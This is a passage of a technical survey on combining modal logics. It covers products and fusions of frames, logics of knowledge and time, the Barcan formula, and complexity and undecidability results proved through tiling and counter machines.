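2. Find a model for Ann. Two worlds w and v that she cannot tell apart are enough, with p true at both and q true only at w.
3. Now make q agree with K_b p. At w, let Bob consider only w possible. At v, add a new world u where p is false and which Bob cannot tell from v.
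4. Give Ann a loop at u. For a longer formula we would attach another of her models there and continue until we had dealt with all the nested operators.

In step 2 we could not have chosen a world where q is true and p is false, because Bob cannot know a falsehood. So we must first find out which combinations of p and q are possible. That question involves fewer alternations between the agents, so the procedure terminates.

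### Multiplying frames

Take two frames, F₁ with worlds W₁ and relation R₁, and F₂ with worlds W₂ and relation R₂. The worlds of the product frame F₁ × F₂ are all the pairs (u, v) with u from W₁ and v from W₂. It has two relations:

- (u, v) leads *horizontally* to (u′, v′) exactly if R₁ leads from u to u′ and v = v′;
- (u, v) leads *vertically* to (u′, v′) exactly if u = u′ and R₂ leads from v to v′.

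For a small example, let the first frame be three moments, 0 → 1 → 2, and let the second be the runs h and t, each of which Bob links to itself and to the other. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Each of the two steps in time occurs once in each run, which gives 4 horizontal links. Each of Bob's four links (h to h, h to t, t to h and t to t) occurs once at each moment, which gives 12 vertical links. The order within a pair makes no difference, so we go on writing the run first. Without the loops, the product is:

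```
(h,0) -----> (h,1) -----> (h,2)
  |            |            |
  b            b            b
  |            |            |
(t,0) -----> (t,1) -----> (t,2)
```

To evaluate ○K_b p at (h, 0), we move right to (h, 1) and then check Bob's possibilities there, which are (h, 1) and (t, 1). To evaluate K_b ○p at (h, 0), we take Bob's possibilities, (h, 0) and (t, 0), and then move right from each. We arrive at the same two points, so the formulas have the same truth value at (h, 0) no matter where p is true.

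The product combines only the frames, so we can choose any valuation on the grid. Some authors have tried to multiply whole models, for example by making p true at a pair when it is true at both coordinates. An atom true at (h, 1) and (t, 2) would then also have to be true at (h, 2). The negation of an atom need not behave this way, so a law could hold for atoms and fail for other formulas. Kurucz notes that all the proposals so far have this defect.

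The product L₁ × L₂ of two logics contains the formulas valid in every product of a frame for L₁ with a frame for L₂. Krister Segerberg introduced the construction in 1973, and Valentin Shehtman did so independently in 1978. Each row of a grid is a copy of the first frame and each column is a copy of the second, so every theorem of the fusion also belongs to the product.

### Three laws of every grid

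The product also contains formulas that the fusion lacks. We write ◇₁φ for ¬□₁¬φ, which is true when R₁ leads to some world where φ is true.

| Law | Axiom | Same axiom with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| left commutativity | ◇₂◇₁p → ◇₁◇₂p | □₁□₂p → □₂□₁p |
| right commutativity | ◇₁◇₂p → ◇₂◇₁p | □₂□₁p → □₁□₂p |
| Church–Rosser | ◇₁□₂p → □₂◇₁p | ◇₂□₁p → □₁◇₂p |

For right commutativity, suppose that ◇₁◇₂p is true at (u, v). Then we can go horizontally to some (u′, v) and from there vertically to some (u′, v′) where p is true. The pair (u, v′) is also in the grid, so we can instead go vertically to (u, v′) and then horizontally to (u′, v′). So ◇₂◇₁p is true at (u, v). The proof of left commutativity is the same with the two routes swapped.

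For the Church–Rosser axiom, suppose that ◇₁□₂p is true at (u, v). Then some horizontal step leads to a point (u′, v) from which every vertical step leads to a point where p is true. Take any vertical step from (u, v) to a point (u, v′). From there we can go horizontally to (u′, v′), where p is true. So ◇₁p is true at (u, v′), and since v′ was arbitrary, □₂◇₁p is true at (u, v). The corresponding frame property is a version of confluence for two relations, which says that a horizontal and a vertical step from the same point can always be completed to a square.

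The card game shows why independent knowers form a fusion. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw one card from their own pack of three, so that nine deals are possible. Ann sees only her own card, so her links join deals that differ at most in Bob's card, and his join deals that differ at most in hers. The deals therefore form a product. Every deal can be reached from any other by one of Ann's links followed by one of Bob's, so if Ann knows that Bob knows something, it is common knowledge between them.

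If they draw from a single pack, the deals 11, 22 and 33 are impossible. From 12, Ann's link leads to 13, and Bob's then leads to 23. Reaching 23 in the opposite order would require going through 22, which is no longer a possible deal. So if p is true everywhere except at 23, then K_b K_a p is true at 12 but K_a K_b p is false there.

### When the three laws are enough

The *commutator* of L₁ and L₂ is their fusion together with the three axioms in the table. All its theorems belong to the product L₁ × L₂. If the product contains no other formulas, L₁ and L₂ are *product-matching*, and the commutator gives a complete axiom system for the product.

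This is not obvious, because many frames satisfy the three laws without being grids. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has looked at the coin, so both link *heads* and *tails* in both directions. Their relations commute and have the Church–Rosser property. But the frame is not a grid, because both agents link the same two worlds, and no two different points in a grid are linked both horizontally and vertically.

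We can nevertheless replace this frame with a grid of four points in two rows and two columns, with the points on one diagonal labelled *heads* and those on the other *tails*. Each row and each column contains one point of each kind, so from any point both agents can reach the same kinds of points as in the original frame. The map from each grid point to the original point of the same kind is called a *p-morphism*, and it leaves the truth of every formula unchanged.

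Dov Gabbay and Valentin Shehtman proved in 1998 that two logics are product-matching if both are Kripke complete and *Horn axiomatisable*. A logic is Horn axiomatisable if it can be given axioms that each either contain no atoms or correspond to a frame property of the form "if certain links exist, then x leads to y". Reflexivity, transitivity, symmetry and the Euclidean property all have this form, and the axiom D can be replaced by one without atoms. The theorem therefore covers any two of K, D, T, K4, S4, KD45 and S5.

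Their proof generalises the coin example. If a formula is not provable in the commutator, it is false in some countable frame that satisfies the three laws. One builds a grid and a map from it onto this frame step by step, adding a row or column whenever a link in the frame has no counterpart in the grid yet. One then adds the links that the Horn properties require. This is always possible, because such a property never requires a new point or a choice between two links.

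Linear time does require such a choice. K4.3 is the logic of transitive frames in which, if x leads to two different points, one of those points leads to the other. This property does not specify which of the two comes first, so the theorem does not apply. K4.3 and S4 are also not product-matching, so some laws of Hintikka's kind of knowledge over linear time do not follow from the three axioms.

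It is less clear whether K4.3 × S5 has a finite axiom system. In *Non-finitely axiomatisable two-dimensional modal logics*, Kurucz and Marcelino (2012) gave the first examples of decidable products that have no finite axiom system even though both component logics do. For some of these products, any axiom system needs infinitely many atoms and arbitrarily deep nesting of operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists K4.3 × S5 among the examples. But in a paper on the finite frames of K4.3 × S5, Kurucz and Marcelino write that neither their negative results nor Gabbay and Shehtman's theorem covers this logic, and that nobody knows whether it has a finite axiom system. Their statement seems more reliable than the encyclopedia's, since it describes the scope of their own results.

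With three factors, the pairwise laws almost never suffice. Three edges that meet at a corner of a three-dimensional grid always belong to a complete cube, but the Church–Rosser property guarantees only the separate squares, which need not fit together into a cube. Kurucz describes a 23-point frame that satisfies all the pairwise laws but refutes a law of K × K × K. No logic between K × K × K and S5 × S5 × S5 has a finite axiom system.

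### Systems of runs that are products

The synchronous systems with perfect recall and no learning are exactly the products of a time line with a set of runs. The main step in the proof is to show that if agent a cannot tell two runs apart at one time, she cannot tell them apart at any time.

1. Suppose (r, n) ~_a (s, m). By synchrony, m = n.
2. By perfect recall and synchrony, she could not tell (r, n − 1) from (s, n − 1) either, as in the proof of KT2. Repeating this takes us back to time 0.
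3. By no learning, she goes through the same local states from (r, n) on as from (s, n) on. So her local state at (r, n + 1) also occurs somewhere in s from time n on, and by synchrony it occurs there at time n + 1. Repeating this covers all later times.

We can therefore define a relation between the runs themselves. Let r ≈_a s mean that a cannot tell r from s at some time, or equivalently at every time. Then (r, n) ~_a (s, m) holds exactly when r ≈_a s and n = m. This is the vertical relation in the product of the time line 0 → 1 → 2 → … with the set of runs under ≈_a. With several agents, the set of runs has one relation for each agent, and the grid still has two dimensions.

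Conversely, every product of this time line with a set on which each agent has an S5 relation comes from such a system. We take the elements of the set as runs, and let agent a's local state at (r, n) consist of the time n and the cell of her relation that contains r. The system is synchronous because the time is part of her local state. She goes through the same local states in any two runs from the same cell, so she has perfect recall and does not learn.

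The axioms correspond as well. If □₁ is ○ and □₂ is K_a, right commutativity becomes K_a ○p → ○K_a p, which is KT2, the axiom for perfect recall in synchronous systems. Left commutativity becomes ○K_a p → K_a ○p, which is KT5, the axiom for no learning in such systems. The Church–Rosser axiom is also KT5, because every point has exactly one next point, so ◇₁ and □₁ both amount to ○.

The completeness theorem of Halpern and colleagues for KT2 and KT5 is therefore a product-matching result for a case that Gabbay and Shehtman's theorem does not cover. The Horn properties in Gabbay and Shehtman's theorem cannot express the requirement that a point have only one successor, because that requirement is an equation between points.

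In a full product, no agent ever learns which run she is in. If Ann cannot rule out run t at the start, she never will, and she can already predict whatever she will know at the next moment. She always knows the time, so she still knows different things at noon and at midnight. But if the truth value of p never changes within a run, as with the side the coin lies on, she either always knows p or never does. A full product therefore fits a player in a blindfold game but not Ann, whose link between the runs is present at time 0 and missing at time 1, which violates left commutativity.

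### Leaving out part of the grid

A weaker construction keeps the coordinates but leaves out some of the points. An *expanding* product that contains a pair (u, v) also contains every pair that (u, v) leads to horizontally in the full grid. A *decreasing* product that contains a pair also contains every pair that leads to it horizontally. If the rows are runs, a run can enter an expanding product late but never drop out, while in a decreasing product it can drop out but never enter late.

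Expanding and decreasing products each give up half of commutativity. There are two routes around a square from (r, 0) to (s, 1). The first goes forward in time to (r, 1) and then changes the run. The second changes the run first, at (s, 0), and then goes forward. In an expanding product, (s, 0) may be missing, so the first route can exist without the second, and right commutativity can fail. Left commutativity holds because (r, 1) must be present whenever (r, 0) is. The Church–Rosser property also holds. In a decreasing product, (r, 1) may be missing instead, so left commutativity can fail, while right commutativity holds.

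The conversation in the consecutive-numbers puzzle gives a decreasing product. The first column contains the whole chain of worlds, and each answer of "I don't know" removes worlds from the next column as people learn from it. A run that drops out has no next moment, so the product is not quite an interpreted system, in which every run goes on forever. A decreasing product can remove points, but it cannot remove the link between two remaining points of a column if their runs are linked. For agents like Ann, it is simpler to keep all the runs and require KT2 without KT5.

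In *A note on relativised products of modal logics*, Kurucz and Zakharyaschev show that left commutativity and the Church–Rosser axiom axiomatise the expanding product if L₁ is K, T, K4, S4 or S5 and L₂ is Horn axiomatisable. When L₁ is S5, the expanding product has the same logic as the full product, because S5's accessibility relation is symmetric and so a row present at one point is also present at every point related to it.

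Expanding products can be reduced to full ones by adding a new atom e, which means "this point is present". The reduction replaces each subformula □₂φ with □₂(e → φ) and requires that e, once true, stays true along the horizontal relation. A decision procedure for the full product therefore gives one for the expanding product.

If we may delete any points we like from a product, the interaction between the two logics usually disappears. Kurucz and Zakharyaschev prove that the logic of all subframes of products is the fusion of the two logics when each is K, T, K4, S4, S5 or S4.3. The game with a single pack of cards is an example of such a subframe, since its six deals form a three-by-three grid without its diagonal.

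The result does not hold for all logics. If each point has at most one successor in each direction, going right and then up leads to the same pair as going up and then right, provided the points on the way are present. In a frame for the fusion, the two routes can end at different worlds. The logic of subframes then lies strictly between the fusion and the product.

### A dimension of objects

The second coordinate can also be an object instead of a run, so that a pair (w, d) consists of a world w and an object d. Let p be true at (w, d) when d has the property P in w. A vertical step changes the object and keeps the world. If every object in a world leads to itself and every other object in that world, then □₂p is true at (w, d) exactly when all objects in w have the property P, which we normally write as ∀x P(x). The vertical relation is then an S5 relation, and Mordchaj Wajsberg showed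 in 1933 that S5 is the same logic as first-order logic with a single variable and only one-place predicates.

A horizontal step changes the world but keeps the object, so □₁p is true at (w, d) exactly when d has P in every world accessible from w. With these translations, the product L × S5 is the one-variable fragment of first-order modal logic over L, which includes formulas such as ∀x □₁P(x).

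| First-order modal logic | Grid |
|---|---|
| every world contains the same objects | full product |
| objects may appear but never disappear | expanding product |
| □₁∀x P(x) → ∀x □₁P(x) (converse Barcan formula) | left commutativity |
| ∀x □₁P(x) → □₁∀x P(x) (Barcan formula) | right commutativity |

The Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, has a counterexample when new objects can appear. Let □₁ mean "at every later time". Even if every house now in the village will always have a red roof, the village may not always have only red roofs, because somebody may build a new house with a grey one. The converse has no such counterexample as long as no house disappears.

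If □₁ is the knowledge operator of an S5 agent, the set of objects cannot grow from one of her possible worlds to another, because the accessibility relation is symmetric. The Barcan formula is then valid, so if Ann knows of each guest that he has arrived, she knows that all the guests have arrived. This semantics therefore cannot represent a host who is unsure how many people she invited. With S4 knowledge, the Barcan formula can fail.

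We can also translate in the other direction. In a synchronous system where Ann has perfect recall and does not learn, K_a quantifies over the runs she cannot rule out, with the time held fixed. KT2 and KT5 are then the Barcan formula and its converse for the operator ○.

### Fusions that share a quantifier

One often needs two modal operators and a quantifier together, for example to say that Ann knows of every message that it will arrive. Neither a product nor a fusion fits, because each operator interacts with the quantifier, as in a product, but the two operators need not interact with each other, as in a fusion. In *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics*, Kontchakov, Shkatov and Wolter (2026) take two one-variable modal logics, one with □₁ and one with □₂, and form the smallest one-variable logic that contains both. From here on, □₁ and □₂ are both modal operators, and the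 quantifier ∀x is an S5 operator that the two logics share. The classical theorems about fusions do not apply, because they assume that the two logics share no modal operator.

Most of the classical results still hold without equality. If the two logics are complete for classes of frames closed under disjoint unions, their fusion is complete too, and if both are decidable, so is the fusion. This is true both when all worlds contain the same objects and when objects may be added. It applies to ordinary validity and to *global consequence*, where ψ follows from φ if ψ is true at all worlds in every model where φ is true at all worlds.

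The proof extends the alternating construction from the beginning of this section. That construction starts with a model for □₁, attaches a model for □₂ to each of its worlds, then attaches a model for □₁ to each new world, and so on. The result is called a *cactus model* because it branches like a cactus. The models must now agree about objects wherever they meet. An object's *type* is the set of relevant formulas that are true of it, and two models fit together at a world if the same types occur there in both. The number of objects of each type does not matter, because a language without equality cannot express how many there are.

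The finite model property holds for validity but fails for global consequence in every fusion of this kind in which each logic has a frame with a link between two different worlds. Kontchakov and colleagues show this with a formula they paraphrase as "every dog has its day". Let a round be an □₁-step from a p-world to a world without p, followed by an □₂-step to another p-world. The formula requires that at each p-world some object lacks the property Q but has it after some round, and that every object with Q keeps it through every round. If the formula is true at all worlds and there is at least one p-world, we can go through one round after another, and after each there are more objects with Q and still one without it. So there must be infinitely many objects. If the formula has to be true only at a single world, it constrains only the first round, and a finite model is enough.

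The fusion of two decidable logics can be undecidable if the language has both equality and *non-rigid* constants, names such as "the champion" that may pick out different objects in different worlds. Kontchakov and colleagues give an example in which the fusion also has no recursive axiom system. Both logics are based on von Wright's 1979 logic of "elsewhere", in which □φ means that φ is true at every *other* world. One allows groups of connected worlds of any size, and the other allows only finite groups.

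The undecidability proof uses a constant, c, to count. Let c name a different object at each world in a finite group of worlds, and let P be true of exactly the objects that c names at some world in the group. Then the number of objects with P equals the number of worlds in the group. If we tie two predicates to the same group in this way, they are true of equally many objects, so we can copy a number from one predicate to another.

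This is enough to express addition and multiplication. To express y = z₁ + z₂, we make two copies with no object in common, one of size z₁ and one of size z₂, and let P_y be true of the objects in either. To express y = z₁ × z₂, we mark z₂ worlds, give each a set of z₁ objects, with no object in two sets, and let P_y be true of all these objects. So for every equation between polynomials with positive whole-number coefficients, some formula is satisfiable exactly when the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers. No algorithm can decide which of these equations have such solutions, so the fusion is undecidable.

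With several operators that all obey K, or all obey S5, validity remains decidable even with equality and non-rigid constants. This includes the logic of several S5 knowers, so Kontchakov and colleagues warn against concluding that equality usually makes fusions undecidable. Global consequence, by contrast, is undecidable in every fusion with equality and non-rigid constants where all worlds contain the same objects and both logics have a frame with a link between two different worlds.

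Their last result drops the first-order vocabulary and concerns any two propositional logics that share an S5 operator. Completeness and decidability carry over to the combination if each logic has models in which every formula that is true somewhere in an S5 cell is true at the same infinite number of worlds in that cell. The worlds of two such models can then be paired one to one, type by type, so both logics can use a single set of worlds. Complete commutators with S5 satisfy this condition. For example, the shared operator could represent Ann's knowledge, and the two logics could describe processes that each commute with it but have no connection with each other.

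## How hard reasoning about knowledge and time becomes

Even if a logic is decidable, the algorithm that decides it may take far too long to be of use. Logicians therefore also measure how the time or memory it needs grows with the length n of the formula. They sort problems into classes:

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| NP | every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time (at most n^k steps for a fixed k) |
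| PSPACE | a polynomial amount of memory is enough |
| EXPTIME | exponential time is enough |
| NEXPTIME | like NP, but the proof and the check may be exponentially long |
| EXPSPACE | an exponential amount of memory is enough |
| 2EXPTIME | doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n), is enough |
| nonelementary | no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time |
| not recursively enumerable | no program can even list all the "yes" answers |

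Each class down to 2EXPTIME includes those above it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. If the valid formulas of a logic are not recursively enumerable, the logic has no complete axiom system, because a program could list everything provable in such a system.

An algorithm for satisfiability also decides validity, since we can apply it to the negation of a formula. The NP and NEXPTIME results below are for satisfiability.

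### Knowledge at a single moment

For one S5 agent, satisfiability is NP-complete, so it is no harder than in propositional logic. Suppose a formula is true at some world w. For each subformula K_a ψ that is false at w, we keep one world of Ann's cell where ψ is false. We then delete all the other worlds except w. The formula is still true at w, and the number of worlds left is at most the formula's length. A computer can quickly check such a small model.

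With two or more agents the problem is PSPACE-complete. A world that we keep for Ann may need further worlds for Bob, and these may need more for Ann. The resulting tree can have exponentially many worlds, but no branch has to be longer than the nesting depth of the operators. An algorithm can therefore check one branch at a time and reuse the memory.

Common knowledge removes this limit on the length of branches. A formula can number the worlds, using n atoms as binary digits, and use C_G to require that each number lead to the next. This forces a branch of 2^n steps. Since the model can also branch along the way, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete.

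### The table of Halpern and Vardi

In the 1980s Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi, partly building on work by Ladner and Reif, determined the complexity of 96 logics of knowledge and time, 48 with linear time and 48 with branching time. Halpern and colleagues summarise the linear-time results, and the table below gives the complexity of validity for those logics. "Several" means at least two agents, and each logic makes only the assumptions listed in its row.

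| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither perfect recall nor no learning (synchrony and unique initial state optional) | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| perfect recall (synchrony and unique initial state optional) | 2EXPTIME | nonelementary | Π¹₁ |
| no learning (perfect recall and synchrony optional) | EXPSPACE | nonelementary | Π¹₁ |
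| no learning, unique initial state | EXPSPACE | co-r.e. | co-r.e. |
| no learning, unique initial state, perfect recall | EXPSPACE | Π¹₁ | Π¹₁ |
| no learning, unique initial state, synchrony (perfect recall optional) | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

Neither "co-r.e." nor Π¹₁ allows a complete axiom system. In the co-r.e. cases a program can at least list the formulas that are *not* valid. In the Π¹₁ cases no program can list either kind. (Halpern and Vardi used their earlier definition of no learning, which agrees with the later one in synchronous systems.)

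Adding time alone makes reasoning only a little harder. In the first row, Ann's cell at one moment need not be related to her cell at the next, so an algorithm can handle knowledge and time in turn, as in a fusion.

Perfect recall and no learning link the cells at different times, so an algorithm must keep track of whole cells. A point's *type* is the set of subformulas that are true there. A formula with 10 subformulas allows at most 2^10 = 1,024 types. We describe Ann's cell by listing the types that occur in it, which gives up to 2^1024 descriptions, a number with 309 digits. If the formula also mentions what Bob knows, we must describe Bob's cell at each point of Ann's cell, and each further change of agent adds another exponential.

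The bounds in the table depend on k, the largest number of alternations between agents in the formula. For example, k = 3 for K_a ¬K_b K_a p. With perfect recall, the time bound is a tower of k + 1 exponentials. With no learning, the memory bound is a tower of k exponentials. For one agent, k is at most 1, which gives 2EXPTIME with perfect recall and EXPSPACE with no learning.

Intuitively, these two classes differ because learning can split an agent's cell. If a synchronous agent with perfect recall never learns, her cell stays together, and an algorithm can follow a single sequence of cells while storing only the current one. If she does learn, splits can occur at every moment and turn the sequence into a tree, and the algorithm must make sure that every branch can continue.

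A less expressive temporal language can avoid the tower of exponentials. *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025) studies a logic in which each world has a regular expression for the observations one can expect there. Agents are synchronous and have perfect recall, but satisfiability is only 2EXPTIME-complete. The paper contrasts this with CTLK, which combines knowledge with branching time and is undecidable.

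### Why a unique initial state can help or harm

With no learning, a unique initial state makes the problem undecidable in two rows and much easier in another. To see why, suppose the agents also have perfect recall. Ann cannot tell any run from any other at the start, and she never learns, so she goes through the same local states in the same order in every run. We can number these states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and perfect recall ensures that none occurs twice. The same is true of Bob.

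Every point then has two coordinates, the number of Ann's state and the number of Bob's. Two points look the same to Ann exactly when they agree in the first coordinate, and to Bob exactly when they agree in the second. Without synchrony, Ann's state may change while Bob's stays the same, so different runs can take different paths through an infinite grid. With synchrony, both states change at every tick of the clock, so the two coordinates are always equal. Only the diagonal of the grid remains, and all agents know the same things. Reasoning about several agents, even with common knowledge, is then no harder than reasoning about one.

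### Tiling a grid

The standard way to prove such logics undecidable is by *tiling*. A tile is a square with a colour on each edge. We have finitely many types of tile and unlimited copies of each, and we may not rotate them. The tiling problem is to decide whether we can cover the infinite grid with one corner, whose squares are the pairs of natural numbers, so that touching edges always have the same colour. No algorithm solves this for every finite set of types, because tiles can encode the computation of any Turing machine, with one step in each row.

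To prove a logic undecidable, we write a formula for each set of tile types that is satisfiable exactly if those types can tile the grid. The case of two synchronous agents with common knowledge, perfect recall and no learning is a good example, since we know that their systems are products of time with a set of runs. Time gives us the horizontal direction. For the vertical direction we use a chain of runs that Ann and Bob link alternately, as in the consecutive-numbers puzzle:

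```
 ...
 r2:   e ----->  e ----->  e -----> ...
       b         b         b
 r1:  ¬e -----> ¬e -----> ¬e -----> ...
       a         a         a
 r0:   e ----->  e ----->  e -----> ...
```

The atom e marks the even rows, and there is one more atom for each tile type. Let G contain Ann and Bob, and let "everywhere" stand for □C_G, which covers all later times and all runs that a chain of links can reach. The formula requires e to be true at the start, and the following to hold everywhere:

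1. e ↔ ○e, so that a row keeps its marking.
2. e → ¬K_a e and ¬e → ¬K_b ¬e. From an even row Ann's link leads to an odd one, and from an odd row Bob's link leads to an even one.
3. Exactly one tile atom is true.
4. If t is true, then at the next moment some tile is true whose left edge matches the right edge of t.
5. If e and t are true, Ann knows that if ¬e, then some tile is true whose bottom edge matches the top edge of t. If ¬e and t are true, Bob knows the same with e in place of ¬e.

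If this formula is true at time 0 of a run r0, condition 2 gives a run r1 that Ann cannot tell from r0, then a run r2 that Bob cannot tell from r1, and so on. The links between runs are the same at all times, so each column of the grid contains the whole chain. Conditions 3 to 5 ensure that the tile atoms describe a correct tiling. Conversely, we can build a system like the one in the diagram from any tiling, and the formula is true in that system.

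If agents can learn, a link may disappear later. But with perfect recall, a link present at time n was also present at all earlier times, so each n gives a correctly tiled strip from time 0 to time n. Infinitely many of these strips agree on the first square, infinitely many of those agree on the second, and continuing in this way gives a tiling of the whole grid. *The Tree of Knowledge in Action* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2006) uses a similar argument with finite squares.

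The argument needs common knowledge, C_G, to reach all the rows. A formula with just K_a and K_b can reach only a fixed number of rows, so the same systems without C_G are decidable, though nonelementary.

### A tile that keeps coming back

The formula so far shows only that validity is undecidable. If a set of tile types cannot tile the grid, it fails on some finite square, so a program can still list all such sets by trying each one on larger and larger squares.

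David Harel's *recurrent* tiling problem is to decide whether there is a tiling in which one chosen tile occurs infinitely often in the bottom row. No finite part of a tiling is enough to show whether the tile will keep recurring. Harel proved that the problem is complete for Σ¹₁, the class of questions about whether there is an infinite object with a given property definable in arithmetic. To express recurrence, we only need to add □◇t₁ to our formula, where t₁ is the atom for the chosen tile. This also works when agents can learn, because r0 is the bottom row of every strip.

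Satisfiability in these logics is therefore Σ¹₁-hard, and validity is Π¹₁-hard. Satisfiability is no harder than Σ¹₁, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is true in some countable system, and whether such an infinite object exists is a Σ¹₁ question.

Researchers still use tiling to settle open questions. In *Diamonds and Dominoes*, Knudstorp (2025) used it to prove that hyperboolean modal logic, whose worlds form a Boolean algebra, is undecidable. Goranko and Vakarelov had asked whether it was decidable.

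### Safe trees and dangerous grids

Van Benthem and Pacuit sum up the pattern in two slogans, "Trees are Safe" and "Grids are Dangerous". The first rests on Michael Rabin's theorem that even a language that can quantify over arbitrary sets of nodes is decidable on the infinite tree where every node has the same finite number of successors. But in a grid, paths that separate can meet again, and the same language is undecidable.

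Their own models are trees of *histories*, finite sequences of events from a finite set, with a relation for each agent between histories. They usually assume that the tree has a single root. No learning here means that if Ann cannot tell two histories apart and the same event follows both, she still cannot tell them apart. Small changes in these assumptions or in the language decide which slogan applies:

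| Condition on the trees | Language | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| none | past and future, no knowledge | decidable |
| synchrony | common knowledge, past and future | decidable |
| no learning | programs | Σ¹₁-complete |
| synchrony and perfect recall | programs | Σ¹₁-complete |
| perfect recall | programs that can also undo events | Σ¹₁-complete |
| perfect recall and no learning | knowledge and single next events | decidable |

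A *program* combines events and agents' links into instructions that one can repeat any number of times, for example "let event l happen, then move to a history that Ann cannot tell from this one". The undecidability proofs need programs because each level of these trees has only finitely many histories, so no column can contain an infinite chain of runs. A program reaches the missing part of the grid by moving back and forth between branches. Halpern and Vardi did not need programs because their systems can start from infinitely many states or branch infinitely.

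In the last row, the models still contain grids, but the language can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead. Van Benthem and Pacuit describe a complete axiom system for the full language of knowledge, common knowledge, past and future, with no conditions on the agents. They suspected that this logic is decidable but had no proof.

### Products of two logics

In a fusion, satisfiability for two S5 agents is PSPACE-complete. If we require their relations to form a product, as when Ann and Bob draw cards from separate packs, it becomes NEXPTIME-complete. Maarten Marx proved the lower bound with a tiling problem for finite squares. With n atoms for the column number and n for the row number, a short formula can describe a grid of 2^n by 2^n points. Kurucz reports that the lower bound holds for every Kripke complete logic between K × K and S5 × S5.

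| Product | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| S5 × S5, K × S5 | NEXPTIME-complete |
| linear time with ○ and U, times S5 | EXPSPACE-complete |
| K4 × S5, S4 × S5 | EXPSPACE-complete |
| K4.3 × S5 | EXPSPACE-hard, in 2EXPTIME |
| K × K, K4 × K | decidable, nonelementary |
| K4 × K4, S4 × S4 | undecidable |
| any product of three between K × K × K and S5 × S5 × S5 | undecidable |

The second line is the one-agent case of Halpern and Vardi's table with synchrony, perfect recall and no learning.

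Older surveys list two other lines as open. Marx conjectured that S4 × S5 is EXPSPACE-complete, but for a long time the best known lower bound was NEXPTIME and the best known upper bound was nondeterministic doubly exponential time. *EXPSPACE-Completeness of the Logics K4xS5 and S4xS5* (2019) confirms the conjecture by giving an algorithm that needs only exponential memory and proving, in its second part, that this much memory is necessary.

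K × K and K4 × K do not have elementary algorithms, which answers the other question. Rybakov's Russian dissertation, *Моделирование логических систем средствами их фрагментов* (2025), shows that both remain nonelementary even for formulas with a single atom. The same is true of K × S5₂, where the second factor has two S5 agents instead of one. As in Halpern and Vardi's table, adding the second agent raises the complexity from a fixed number of exponentials to an unbounded tower.

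K × K is decidable because the truth of each formula depends only on points within a fixed number of steps in each direction. In K4 × K4, transitivity lets a formula describe all the points ahead, as the tiling argument requires. But no operator picks out the next point, so a formula cannot directly compare neighbouring tiles.

David Gabelaia and colleagues found a way round this in 2005, which Kurucz presents in detail. Two extra atoms act as colours for the columns and rows, so that a change of colour counts as one step. Further formulas then force an infinite series of points x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, where xₙ can see exactly n steps in both directions. These points stand for the squares of the grid, counted diagonal by diagonal:

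```
 5
 2   4
 0   1   3
```

Square 4 has square 2 on its left and square 1 below it. Another atom, *left*, records the number of each square's left neighbour. This number goes up by one with each square along a diagonal, so a formula can define it from the previous one. The number of the square below is usually one less than the left neighbour's, so formulas can find that square too and then compare the colours.

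K4 × K4 is thus undecidable, even though the axioms for K4 and the three laws of the grid axiomatise it completely. For some products, such as that of two copies of the natural numbers ordered by <, the valid formulas are not even recursively enumerable. Such complexity also means that some commutators from the last section are not complete for any class of frames. One example is the commutator of K4 and GL.3, where GL.3 is the logic of transitive linear frames without infinite ascending chains. Every Kripke complete logic between this commutator and the product of K4 and GL.3 is Π¹₁-hard, and so not recursively enumerable. But the commutator has finitely many axioms, so a program can list its theorems.

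With three factors, a product logic can be undecidable even without transitivity. Roger Maddux proved S5 × S5 × S5 undecidable by reducing the word problem for semigroups to it. K × K × K is also undecidable, although it has the finite model property. That property often yields an algorithm that searches for a proof and a finite countermodel at the same time, but here the search fails because no algorithm can tell whether a given finite frame is a frame for the logic. Rybakov shows that a single atom is again enough for undecidability. But if every point has at most one successor in each direction, products of any number of factors are decidable.

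### Counting to one

K4.3 × S5 is decidable, but a small change to its language makes the product undecidable. The change is to replace the S5 operator with von Wright's "elsewhere" operator, which lets a formula express that exactly one object has a certain property. Hampson and Kurucz (2014) prove this in *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting*.

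Hampson and Kurucz use counter machines instead of tiles. Such a machine has a few counters that hold natural numbers, and it can add one, subtract one or test for zero. They represent the value of a counter at a given time by the number of objects with some property. To add one, a formula requires exactly one new object to acquire the property, which "elsewhere" is needed to express. They left open whether K4 × "elsewhere", with branching instead of linear time, is decidable.

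### What expanding domains restore

Expanding products, in which objects or runs may appear later but never disappear, can be decidable where full products are not, because the counters of the machines they encode become unreliable. Hampson and Kurucz describe a machine's run backwards, from its last step to its first. An object that appears as time passes in the model therefore disappears as the computation proceeds, and a counter may lose part of its value.

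An algorithm can decide whether such a *lossy* machine ever reaches a given state, so the logic with "elsewhere" and expanding domains is decidable over finite linear orders. It remains undecidable over the natural numbers, where a formula can also express that the machine has runs that visit a state arbitrarily often.

The decidable logic with "elsewhere" is Ackermann-hard, so no primitive recursive function bounds the time needed to decide it. A function is *primitive recursive* if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Every tower of exponentials is primitive recursive, even one whose height depends on n, but the Ackermann function grows faster than every primitive recursive function.

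Something similar happens with two transitive logics. GL is the logic of transitive frames without infinite ascending chains. The full product GL × GL is undecidable, but Gabelaia and colleagues proved in 2006 that the expanding product is decidable. Their algorithm looks for a model in which each horizontal point carries a finite tree of vertical points, labelled with the formulas true there. If one of these trees fits inside a later one on the same branch, we can remove what lies between them to get a smaller model. So the algorithm only needs to search for models where this never happens.

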